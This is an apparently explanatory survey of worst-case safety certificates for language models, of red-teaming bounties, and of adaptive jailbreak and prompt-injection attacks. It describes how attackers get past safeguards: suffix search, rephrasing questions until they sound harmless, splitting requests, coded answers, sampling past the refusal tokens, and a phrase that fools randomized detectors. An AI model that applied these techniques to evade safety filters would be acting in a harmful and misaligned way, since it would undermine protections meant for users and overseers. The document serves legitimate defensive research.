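# Worst-case safety certification of large language models against adversarial prompts

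## What a worst-case safety certificate claims

A large language model is a program that continues text. A user supplies a prompt, and the model writes a response. Developers train these models on a large body of writing, then train them again to refuse certain requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, but the refusals are not reliable. An *adversarial prompt* is an input designed to make a model produce output that its safety measures should prevent. Since 2023, attackers have had programs that write such prompts.

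Developers test models to find adversarial prompts, but even after a thousand failed attempts, the next one might succeed. A *worst-case safety certificate* is a proved statement that a safety property holds for every prompt in a stated set, including prompts nobody has tried. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Researchers have applied it to neural networks since about 2017, mostly to image classifiers, which give one fixed answer per input. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a certificate for them must also account for probabilities.

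### From a prompt to a response

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each vocabulary entry as the next token. A separate rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the loop repeats until the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length cap. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product with one factor per token:

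$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} M(y_\ell \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ are the tokens of the response. The picking rule is the *decoding strategy*. The common ones are:

- Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time, so that a prompt has only one possible response.
- Top-k sampling, which keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from them at random.
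- Top-p or nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, then rescales and draws. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed it because the set grows when many continuations are plausible and shrinks when few are.

The program also divides the model's raw scores by a setting called temperature before converting them to probabilities, so low temperatures favour the top token and high temperatures spread the probability out. Division by zero is undefined, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that software offering "temperature 0" usually switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding instead.

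A *safety judge* then classifies each response as harmful or not. The judge can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) allows any of these, as long as the judge gives a yes or no for each piece of text. A *jailbreak* is a case in which an adversarial prompt produces a response that the judge classifies as harmful.

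### The general form of a certificate

With those pieces in place, a certificate has this form: for every prompt $x$ in a set $S$, the probability that system $M$, under decoding strategy $D$, gives a response that judge $J$ calls harmful is at most $p$. In symbols:

$$\forall x \in S: \quad \Pr_{y \sim D(M,x)}\big[J(x,y) = 1\big] \le p$$

(This $p$ is unrelated to the threshold in top-p sampling.) Changing any of the five letters produces a different claim, which may be false even when the original is true.

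The *threat model* $S$ specifies which prompts the adversary may use. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who adds tokens to a harmful request. The attacker may add them at the end (a suffix), insert them as one block anywhere, or scatter them through the request (an infusion). Every suffix is also an infusion, so a certificate for infusions of up to 20 tokens also covers suffixes of up to 20 tokens. A certificate for those suffixes, however, does not cover all infusions of the same length. Neither certificate covers an attacker who adds more than 20 tokens or rewrites the request.

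$M$ has to mean the system people actually run. If it includes a guardrail classifier, a separate model that blocks harmful prompts or responses, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, point out that anyone who downloads the model's weights can remove that filter, and a certificate for the filtered system then no longer applies. The order in which the computer adds numbers also matters. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, which comes out as 0 in standard double-precision arithmetic with downward rounding, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ comes out as 1. They built networks that exploit such differences to behave differently on particular hardware than they do in theory, and the verifiers they tested did not detect this.

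A toy case shows the effect of $D$. Suppose a model's first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.95, "Sure" with probability 0.04 and "Well" with probability 0.01. "Sure" always leads to a harmful response, and the other two never do.

| Decoding strategy | Probability of a harmful response |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 |
| Top-p with threshold 0.9 | 0 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 4% |
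| Sampling at temperature 2 | 16% |

A certificate with $p = 0$ is true of this model under greedy decoding but false at temperature 1, although the weights and the prompt are the same. In a real model, Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to a single prompt and found no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 but four at temperature 1.0. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* that seemingly minor changes to decoding settings can dramatically alter a model's vulnerability. For this reason, Wadhwa and colleagues limit their guarantees to the model's raw probabilities at temperature 1.

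$J$ is the most awkward of the five because harmfulness has no complete formal definition, so a proof can only refer to a particular judge. In their toxicity experiments, Wadhwa and colleagues count a response as a violation when the classifier Detoxify scores it at 0.5 or above. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 or using another classifier would change which responses violate the property. If the judge misses a kind of harm, a valid certificate can still leave users exposed to it. Benchmarks and attack studies share this weakness because they rely on the same judges.

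A value of $p$ that looks small for one response may be large for an attacker who can sample many. If $p = 0.001$ and the attacker samples 1,000 independent responses to the same prompt, the chance of at least one harmful response can still be as high as $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The certificate uses $p$ to bound the *total* probability of all harmful responses. Lin and colleagues ask a narrower question, whether any single harmful response is likelier than a threshold. A million harmful responses with probability $10^{-8}$ each could all fall below such a threshold and still add up to 1%.

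Some certificates also attach a confidence level, which readers easily confuse with $p$. Suppose the judge finds all of 1,000 sampled responses to one prompt harmless. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, then gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the probability that the model responds harmfully to that prompt, with 99% confidence. The confidence level means that the method produces a true bound in at least 99% of such experiments. Neither number applies to other prompts.

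The formula does not measure usefulness. A system that answers every prompt with the same refusal satisfies it with $p = 0$ for any $S$. A certificate is therefore informative only alongside a measurement of how the system treats ordinary requests. Kumar and colleagues report the share of harmless prompts their filter lets through.

### Attacks bound robustness from above, proofs from below

*Worst-case robustness* is how well a system does against the most damaging input in the threat model, whether or not anyone can find that input. Write $h(x)$ for the probability of a harmful response to prompt $x$. Robustness over $S$ is then

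$$R(S) = 1 - \max_{x \in S} h(x)$$

An attacker who finds one prompt $x'$ in $S$ with $h(x') = 0.3$ has shown that the maximum is at least 0.3, so robustness is at most 0.7. A certificate with $p = 0.1$ would show that the maximum is at most 0.1, so robustness is at least 0.9. If someone produced both results for the same system, either the proof or one of its assumptions would have to be wrong. With a valid proof, the true maximum always lies between the highest value of $h$ found by an attack and the lowest upper bound proved. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue for reporting both bounds together in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*.

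The same reasoning applies when robustness is measured as a share of requests. Suppose the adversary can alter each of 100 harmful requests within the same limits. If attacks succeed on 70 and proofs rule out a successful attack on another 10, robustness lies between 10% and 30%, because it is unknown whether the remaining 20 can be attacked successfully. Better attacks would lower the upper bound, and better proofs would raise the lower bound.

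A *failed* attack does not move either bound. For defences that add randomness, a low attack success rate can badly overstate robustness. Chen and colleagues measured more than 60% robustness for some randomized safety detectors with an attack that searched over 20-token suffixes, because the randomness disrupted the search. Yet the plain words "do not answer this question" are enough to switch such a detector's verdict to safe.

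"Upper bound" and "lower bound" swap meanings in papers that measure harm rather than robustness. Nazeri and colleagues compute a "lower bound" on the probability of harmful output for one prompt by finding harmful responses and adding up their probabilities. In this report's terms, that is an upper bound on robustness. It is rigorous and can prove that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

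### Soundness and completeness

A *verifier* is a program that takes a claim of this kind and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász and colleagues define the two properties people want from it. A verifier is *sound* if every claim for which it returns "true" holds, and *complete* if it returns "true" for every claim that holds.

Either property is trivial to get alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "true" is complete. A program that runs an attack and returns "true" if the attack fails is also complete, as Szász and colleagues observe, because the attack cannot find a successful adversarial input where none exists. But it isn't sound, because the attack may miss one that does exist. Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail, is likewise complete but not sound whenever someone treats finding no failures as proof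 that there are none.

Usage of "sound" and "complete" varies a little. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine, and calls a verifier complete if it produces either a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. The program that always answers "true" is not complete by this definition.

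Soundness matters more than completeness for safety, because an unsound verifier can certify false claims, while an incomplete one only leaves some true claims unproved. Exact verification is also NP-complete for a common class of neural networks, so in the worst case every known exact method becomes impractically slow as networks grow. Methods for large networks therefore usually give up completeness and keep soundness. Soundness depends on careful programming as well as correct mathematics, and *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that bugs can make a verifier unsound in practice even when its design is sound.

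### How large the sets are, and why a proof need not list them

Take a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a realistic size. The number of possible 20-token suffixes is

$$128{,}000^{20} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{102}$$

The number of possible prompts of exactly 100,000 tokens has more than half a million digits. Even in a ten-token request, there are about 1.3 million ways to replace one token and about 740 billion ways to replace two.

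The set of possible responses is also large. Lin and colleagues calculate that top-k sampling with $k = 10$ allows up to $10^{20}$ different 20-token responses to a single prompt. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all.

A proof can cover more cases than anyone could list by using something they all have in common. Kumar and colleagues do this for suffixes. Their procedure erases up to 20 tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of these as harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt. If the filter recognises a harmful request $P$ and an attacker appends a suffix of 20 tokens or fewer, one of the shortened versions must be exactly $P$, so the filter catches it. The 21 filter checks therefore cover all $10^{102}$ suffixes, whatever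 they contain.

Another method is to push a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose part of a network computes $2a - b + 1$, where $a$ and $b$ can each be anything from 0 to 1. The smallest possible value is 0, at $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so one calculation shows that the output is never negative for infinitely many inputs. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes this technique, interval bound propagation, as requiring the least computation of the incomplete verifiers. It is incomplete because the ranges it computes can be too wide. Given $a - a$, basic interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $a$ as unrelated and returns the range from $-1$ to 1, although the answer is always 0. The result is still sound, but it may be too loose to prove the claim.

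The probabilities of a model's responses to a prompt must sum to one, which greatly reduces the work of verification. If a model gives one particular refusal with probability 0.97, all its other responses together have probability at most 0.03, however many there are. Wadhwa and colleagues base their verifier on this kind of calculation.

A large amount of data does not make up for the lack of such a handle. *BarrierSteer* (2026) presents a defence that borrows a method engineers use in control theory to keep a machine inside a safe region, and states that the defence carries no worst-case guarantee. The safe region has to be learned from a finite set of examples, which cannot cover all possible generations. The learned classifier can also classify a model's internal state as safe when that state still leads to unsafe text.

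### Why image neighbourhoods do not carry over to text

Most of the theory of certified robustness grew up around image classifiers. There the threat model is a small neighbourhood of a given picture $x^*$, namely all pictures within distance $\epsilon$ of it:

$$S = \{x : \lVert x - x^* \rVert \le \epsilon\}$$

The certificate guarantees that every picture in $S$ gets the same label as $x^*$. This is a sensible requirement because changing each pixel by an invisible amount does not turn a cat into a dog.

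Text has no comparable notion of a harmless small change. Chen and colleagues give the example of "how to make a bomb", which becomes "how to make a cake" when one token changes. A safety detector should change its verdict here, so no correct certificate can promise the same verdict under every one-token replacement in that sentence. They estimate that this limits any such certificate to about two changed words on average for AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

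Appending "Do not answer this" to a request for bomb-making instructions arguably makes it benign, and Chen and colleagues conclude that a detector certified against arbitrarily long suffixes is too rigid. The erasing procedure of Kumar and colleagues would still flag that prompt. The objection seems right about what the prompt means, but the result is a false alarm on an odd prompt, which a developer may gladly accept. The problem is also specific to certificates for detectors, which label prompts. In the general form above, $J$ judges the response, so $S$ can contain the cake question without trouble, since a cake recipe is a harmless answer to it.

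The assumption that attackers make only small changes also fails for language models. Someone who alters a picture often wants the change to go unnoticed, but someone who wants a chatbot to explain bomb-making is the only person reading the prompt. Kumar and colleagues note that such a user has no reason to keep the changes subtle. The suffixes that automated attacks produce are often obvious gibberish and are sometimes longer than the request itself.

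Randomized smoothing, which averages a model's verdict over many randomly altered copies of an input, also gives weaker guarantees for text than for images. It works on images because the random noise can be far larger than the attack. Chen and colleagues put the noise at about 776 times the size of a typical adversarial change for a standard photograph. The distributions of noisy copies of the original and attacked pictures then overlap almost completely. With text, if the method masks each token with probability 0.1 and the attacker has replaced three tokens, a noisy copy of one prompt can match a noisy copy of the other only when the mask hides all three, which happens one time in a thousand. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates do not cover the long, natural-sounding prompts that people write by hand.

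## What red teaming can and cannot establish

Human red teamers mostly write long prompts by hand, and those certificates do not cover such prompts. A developer invites people to attack a system, pays them for what they find, and reports how successful they were. What such a report proves depends on who attacked, what they could see, how long they tried and how the organisers decided whether an attack had worked.

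### One exercise from start to finish

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming exercise at Anthropic. The target was the company's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the response as the model produced it and could stop it at any token. Anthropic had trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

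Anthropic ran the exercise through HackerOne, which organises rewards for outsiders who find security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of them participated actively, including academics, experienced red teamers and newcomers. Anthropic told them how the system was built.

Participants tried to find a *universal jailbreak*, a prompting strategy that gets a model to give detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. Anthropic set ten questions and paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many the attack got the model to answer. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could then try once more.

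The safety judge was a language model with a rubric. To build the rubric, the team had a model without safety training answer each question, then listed the key information in its answers. A participant's response passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average.

The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, and none answered all ten. When the graders required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. The system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made this version impractical to deploy.

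About 183 people, under these rules and with these rewards, did not find a strategy that passed this rubric on all ten questions. Even the partial successes need careful interpretation, because the best reports mostly reworded the questions until they sounded harmless or drew out very long answers that earned rubric points through their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the weakest part of the setup was probably the grading, not the classifiers.

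### What follows from a failed attack

A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but a failed attack changes neither the upper nor the lower bound on robustness. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that red teaming establishes "only the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible".

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later Anthropic paper (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports similar bounties on four systems, this time with eight questions. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack elicits answers to more than five of the eight at half the unguarded model's level of detail.

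| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for flagged exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the third system, but expert red teamers working outside the bounty found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the table accurately reports the participants' results, but it does not mean that the system had no universal jailbreaks.

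The production version first checks each exchange with a classifier that uses the protected model's internal activations and needs very little compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The bounty participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system without finding a universal jailbreak. The system refuses only 0.05% of production traffic, so this result does not come from refusing everything. The result is encouraging, but given what happened with the third system, it does not show that no universal jailbreak exists.

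One vulnerability in 198,000 queries also looks like a failure probability of about 0.0005%. It isn't one, because attackers do not draw their prompts at random. Someone who has the one working attack can use it again, and for that person the failure rate may be close to 100%. (Confidence intervals from sampled tests need prompts drawn from a stated distribution.)

The comparison between systems is weaker than it looks in the table, too. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries came at random, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. The production version may well be the most robust of the four, but a single vulnerability is weak evidence for a ranking.

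The first system has the same two-classifier design as the one in the 2025 exercise, where nobody found a universal jailbreak. This time participants found four, after an average of 27 self-reported hours each. The newer version used smaller classifiers and refused far less, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from weaker protection and how much from better attacks.

### When the attack is the weak part

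A defence can also score well because the attack against it is poor. Chen and colleagues tested this with a *white-box* attack, in which the attacker has full access to the model and the defence and can calculate how changes to the prompt affect the output. They corrected a fault in an existing attack program. While searching for a suffix, the program sometimes split text into tokens differently than the model did when generating a response, so a suffix that looked successful could fail in use. The correction reduced the measured robustness of most deterministic defences, those without a random component, by more than 30%.

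The table gives the robustness they measured on three open models after the correction.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPL (filters out improbable text) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ICD (adds example refusals to the prompt) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Self Reminder (adds a safety instruction) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAT (adds optimised protective text) | 0% | 2% | 0% |
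| Uniform (replaces tokens at random) | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Absorb (masks tokens at random) | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM (changes characters at random) | 62% | 68% | 64% |

The last three defences are randomized and appear to work far better than the rest, but Chen and colleagues call these defences' scores "extremely loose" upper bounds. The attack program improves a suffix in small steps, keeping changes that bring the model closer to a harmful response. Under a randomized defence, the same suffix gets a different result each time, so the program cannot identify which changes helped. It can then miss even a suffix as simple as an instruction not to answer, so without a proved lower bound, the true value behind a score of 82% could be anywhere from 0% to 82%.

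The paper also cautions against overinterpreting the 0% results. Real attackers usually know much less about a commercial system than this attack assumes, so a defence with 0% worst-case robustness may still stop most of the attacks it faces. The paper describes the deterministic defences as the most practical ones currently available.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most published tests of language model defences are too easy. Researchers typically reuse a fixed list of old attacks or run a generic attack program with little compute. An *adaptive* attacker instead studies the particular defence and changes the attack to suit it.

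The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences in this way. Their automated methods were gradient-based search, reinforcement learning (in which a language model learns from feedback to write better attacks) and a genetic search that repeatedly varies the most promising prompts. They also ran a public contest. The attacker's access ranged from the full model weights to only the final output, and the team deliberately set no tight limit on computing power.

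Most of the 12 defences guard against *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. Others guard against jailbreaks. The percentages below are attack success rates, so a higher percentage means a weaker defence.

- Prompting defences add or repeat instructions. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. An adaptive attack on RPO, a prompting defence against jailbreaks, reached 98%.
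- Other defences train the model on known attacks. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for attackers, which rose to 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, the adaptive attack succeeded every time.
- Detectors screen text before or after the model handles it. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.
- Some defences rely on a secret. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task and checks whether it still takes the same actions. Attacks on a Llama model succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about MELON, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

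The clearest evidence that fixed tests can miss vulnerabilities comes from GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. The standard injection attack never succeeded against it, but adaptive search with at most 800 queries per scenario succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Successful searches typically needed about 58 queries.

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had a first prize of $8,000. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

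The contest also shows that an average can be far from the worst case. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. That reduction is useful, but an attacker who needs only one working prompt could still find one.

These results do not show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix the model's plan of action before it reads untrusted text, because the attack could not have succeeded against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Those systems, however, suit only a limited set of tasks.

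### Failures that nobody specified

A proof covers only the system and property that someone specified, so red teaming can find failures in parts of the running system that nobody thought to describe. In the 2025 exercise, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. A proof that the classifier recognises every harmful response would not have prevented this, because the error occurred after the classifier had flagged the response.

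Red teamers also found weaknesses in how Anthropic had divided work between its two classifiers. Some attacks broke a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. Others had the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt, which the response classifier never saw. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave one classifier both the prompt and the response, which roughly halved the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query in their bounties.

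The same team measured how much a jailbreak damages the answers it obtains. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this type. A certificate with a yes-or-no judge does not record this loss of accuracy, although it matters a great deal to someone who needs correct instructions. The damage also differed between the two attacks, so a future attack might do less.

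### Attacker effort as a measure

Even if every system eventually breaks, red teaming can measure how much work it takes to break one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but that the effort required varied widely. For two systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one system's protections against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to break the other's.

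Progress in defending models against jailbreaks is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that models with openly available weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between capability and robustness, and attributes differences in robustness mostly to how much work developers put into their defences.

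*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's newest post on universal jailbreaks, introduces an automated technique that generates them against the systems that had held up best. Such automation makes hours of expert work a less stable measure of robustness, because computer time can replace some of those hours.

Others measure effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a scale for rating individual jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across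 capability gains*, it includes scores from zero to three for how easily people can find a jailbreak and how easily they can use it.

The time a red team needs to break a defence is useful evidence. A defence that takes an expert seven hours to break will stop many people with less skill or patience, and the UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer. Delay also gives others time to prepare for the misuse. Sharma and colleagues add that a dangerous project may need answers to many questions. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting one at all ten steps of a project is about 0.6%. But real attackers can rephrase a question and try again, so the true figure could be much higher.

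Red teaming results do not certify worst-case safety, because the effort behind a successful attack is only an upper bound on the effort the easiest attack requires. An attack that took an expert seven hours proves that the system can be broken in that time, but it does not rule out a method that takes ten minutes. A thousand hours of failed attempts would not rule out such a method either.

An attack can also take much less effort after the first success. The 10-minute result above came from a vulnerability that was already public, so the testers only had to find it and apply it. A developer who hosts the model can repair a known weakness, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

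A defence can count as strong if breaking it takes enough computation. Nasr and colleagues give the example of cryptography, where breaking a good scheme would take more computation than current technology can deliver. They do not count a defence as strong if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

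## Searching the possible responses to one prompt

Red teamers look for prompts that make a model fail. Someone with access to the model's next-token probabilities can instead keep one prompt fixed and search its possible responses. The responses form a tree in which the root is the prompt and each branch adds a token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path. Ordinary sampling follows one path at a time and mostly ends up on likely ones, but a search program can deliberately follow an unlikely path and calculate its exact probability.

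The search can stop as soon as it finds one harmful response that is likely enough to matter. It can also add up the probabilities of all the responses it has checked, which takes longer but bounds the total probability of harm.

### The jailbreak oracle problem

Lin and colleagues define the *jailbreak oracle problem* as deciding whether a given model, prompt and decoding strategy can produce, with a probability at or above some threshold, a single response that the safety judge classifies as a jailbreak. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers one kind of question. The problem is easy under greedy decoding, which allows only one response, but sampling allows far too many to check them all.

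A fixed threshold would work badly, because every extra token makes a response less probable. Suppose a model gives each token on a typical path a probability of 0.8. A particular 20-token response then has a probability of about 1%, and a particular 200-token response has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. A threshold of one in a million would admit the short response and exclude the long one, although both are typical of the model. The threshold therefore depends on the length $n$:

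$$L_n = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\Pr(r_{1:n})\big], \qquad \tau(n) = \epsilon \cdot L_n$$

Here $r$ is a random response of at least $n$ tokens, and $L_n$ is the average probability of its first $n$ tokens. The user chooses $\epsilon$, which sets how much less likely a jailbreak may be than a typical response. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, the threshold in the example is about $10^{-6}$ for 20 tokens and $4 \times 10^{-24}$ for 200.

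A search can end in three ways:

- Sat means that the program found a jailbreak above the threshold. It returns the response, so anyone with the same model and judge can check it.
- Unsat means that the program ran out of paths to explore without finding one.
- Timeout means that it ran out of time first, which leaves the question open.

Lin and colleagues describe $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ as corresponding to jailbreaks that may appear once in every 10,000 generations. That does not follow from their definition, because $\epsilon$ is relative to the likelihood of a typical response, which is usually far below 1. In the example, a 20-token jailbreak at the threshold would appear about once in a million generations. The definition also averages over responses to the prompt under test, but in their experiments the team estimated this average from a selection of benign prompts. If a model refuses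 in a few stock phrases, its refusals are more predictable than its answers to ordinary questions, so the threshold used was probably lower than the one defined.

### How BOA searches

Lin and colleagues built a program called BOA to solve the problem. It works as follows:

1. BOA samples ten responses with the model's usual decoding strategy. If the judge calls one of them a jailbreak and its probability reaches the threshold, BOA returns it and stops.
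2. Otherwise, BOA puts the possible first tokens into a queue.
3. It takes the most promising entry from the queue and extends it by each next token that the decoding strategy allows. It drops any extension whose probability falls below the threshold for its length.
4. The judge checks the extensions that remain. If one is a jailbreak, BOA returns it.
5. If not, BOA scores each extension and puts it back into the queue. It repeats the process from step 3 until it finds a jailbreak, empties the queue or runs out of time.

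To score a partial response, BOA generates ten continuations of 200 tokens each. A modified judge rates each one from 1 to 10 for how fully it carries out the request, and the average rating becomes the partial response's priority. The search ends if any continuation is a jailbreak.

For the first 20 tokens of a response, BOA chooses evenly among all the tokens that keep the response above the threshold. It then uses the model's own probabilities. Earlier research found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, where a well-trained model puts nearly all its probability on the beginning of a refusal. Choosing evenly gets the search past that point, and ordinary sampling then keeps the text coherent.

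Judging is slow, so a simple filter first looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" in the opening two sentences. BOA gives obvious refusals a low priority but keeps them in the queue because models sometimes refuse and then comply. Together with batching and a store of earlier verdicts, the filter raised the number of sequences judged per prompt from about 990 to about 9,700.

The pruning in step 3 can discard a response that meets the definition of a jailbreak, because the threshold falls as the response gets longer. BOA can therefore empty its queue and still miss a jailbreak. In the example above, the threshold for one token is $8 \times 10^{-5}$, so BOA would drop a first token with probability $5 \times 10^{-5}$. If the next nine tokens each had probability 0.95, the ten-token response would have probability $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is above the ten-token threshold of $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$.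 Pruning would be safe with a fixed threshold, since adding tokens can't raise a response's probability.

### What BOA found

The team ran BOA on eight open-weight models released between 2023 and 2025, with 128 harmful requests, ten minutes per request and $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$. The requests came from two published benchmarks and covered 11 categories of harm. The table shows the share of requests for which each method found a jailbreak, with every model at its default decoding settings.

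| Model | Plain sampling | Beam search | BOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 91.4% | 84.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 32.0% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 11.7% | 14.1% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 14.1% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 14.1% | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 10.9% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 4.7% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 3.9% | 3.1% | 7.0% |

Plain sampling kept drawing responses until it found a jailbreak or had processed as many tokens as BOA. Beam search keeps only the few likeliest partial responses at each step. BOA did best on every model, but by varying amounts. It raised the number of jailbroken requests from 15 to 31 on Llama 3.1 8B and from five to nine on Llama 2. On Vicuna and Gemma, sampling alone found nearly everything that BOA found. The three largest models ran with compressed weights, so their results strictly apply only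 to the compressed versions.

BOA can also recheck attacks that seemed to fail. Many attack studies test only the greedy response to an adversarial prompt. One set of optimised prompts succeeded 25% of the time against Llama 3.1 under greedy decoding, and BOA found jailbreaks for 39% of them. For a set of prompts against Qwen 3, the rate rose from 13% to 47%. Lin and colleagues conclude that greedy evaluation severely underestimates vulnerability. That seems right if vulnerability means that a jailbreak exists, but the higher rates are weaker evidence of how often an attacker would see one, since BOA accepts responses that ordinary sampling would very rarely produce.

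Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training so that it learns to stay safe despite this, held up well as a defence. BOA found no jailbreaks in a model trained this way at its default settings, and found them for only three of the 128 requests under top-k sampling with $k = 5$. The paper doesn't report a timeout rate for that test, so it is unclear how many searches finished.

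### How decoding and the judge change the results

Changing the decoding strategy had a much larger effect than changing the search method. On Llama 3.1 8B, the discovery rate was 24% with the default top-p sampling and above 90% with top-k sampling at $k = 5$, 10 and 20.

This is because the two strategies cut off unlikely tokens differently. If the model is nearly certain to open with a refusal, top-p sampling drops every other opening. Top-k sampling with $k = 5$ always keeps five tokens, however improbable the last four are, and one of those four may lead to a harmful answer. A discovery rate above 90% therefore means that the search found at least one sufficiently likely path to a jailbreak for over 90% of the requests, not that the model complies with 90% of them.

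For 30 of the 128 requests, BOA found no jailbreak at the default settings but found one under the alternatives. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training overfits to the default decoding settings. But the top-p cut-off could produce the same pattern without overfitting, because it excludes unlikely paths whether or not the training used it. Either way, a developer can infer little about one setting from an Unsat answer under another. This matters most for open-weight models, where users choose the settings themselves.

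Lowering the likelihood threshold also uncovers more jailbreaks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the search found jailbreaks for 12.5% of requests with $\epsilon = 1$ and 31.3% with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. At $\epsilon = 1$, a jailbreak must be at least as likely as a typical response of its length, so the search did not need unlikely responses to find jailbreaks for that 12.5%.

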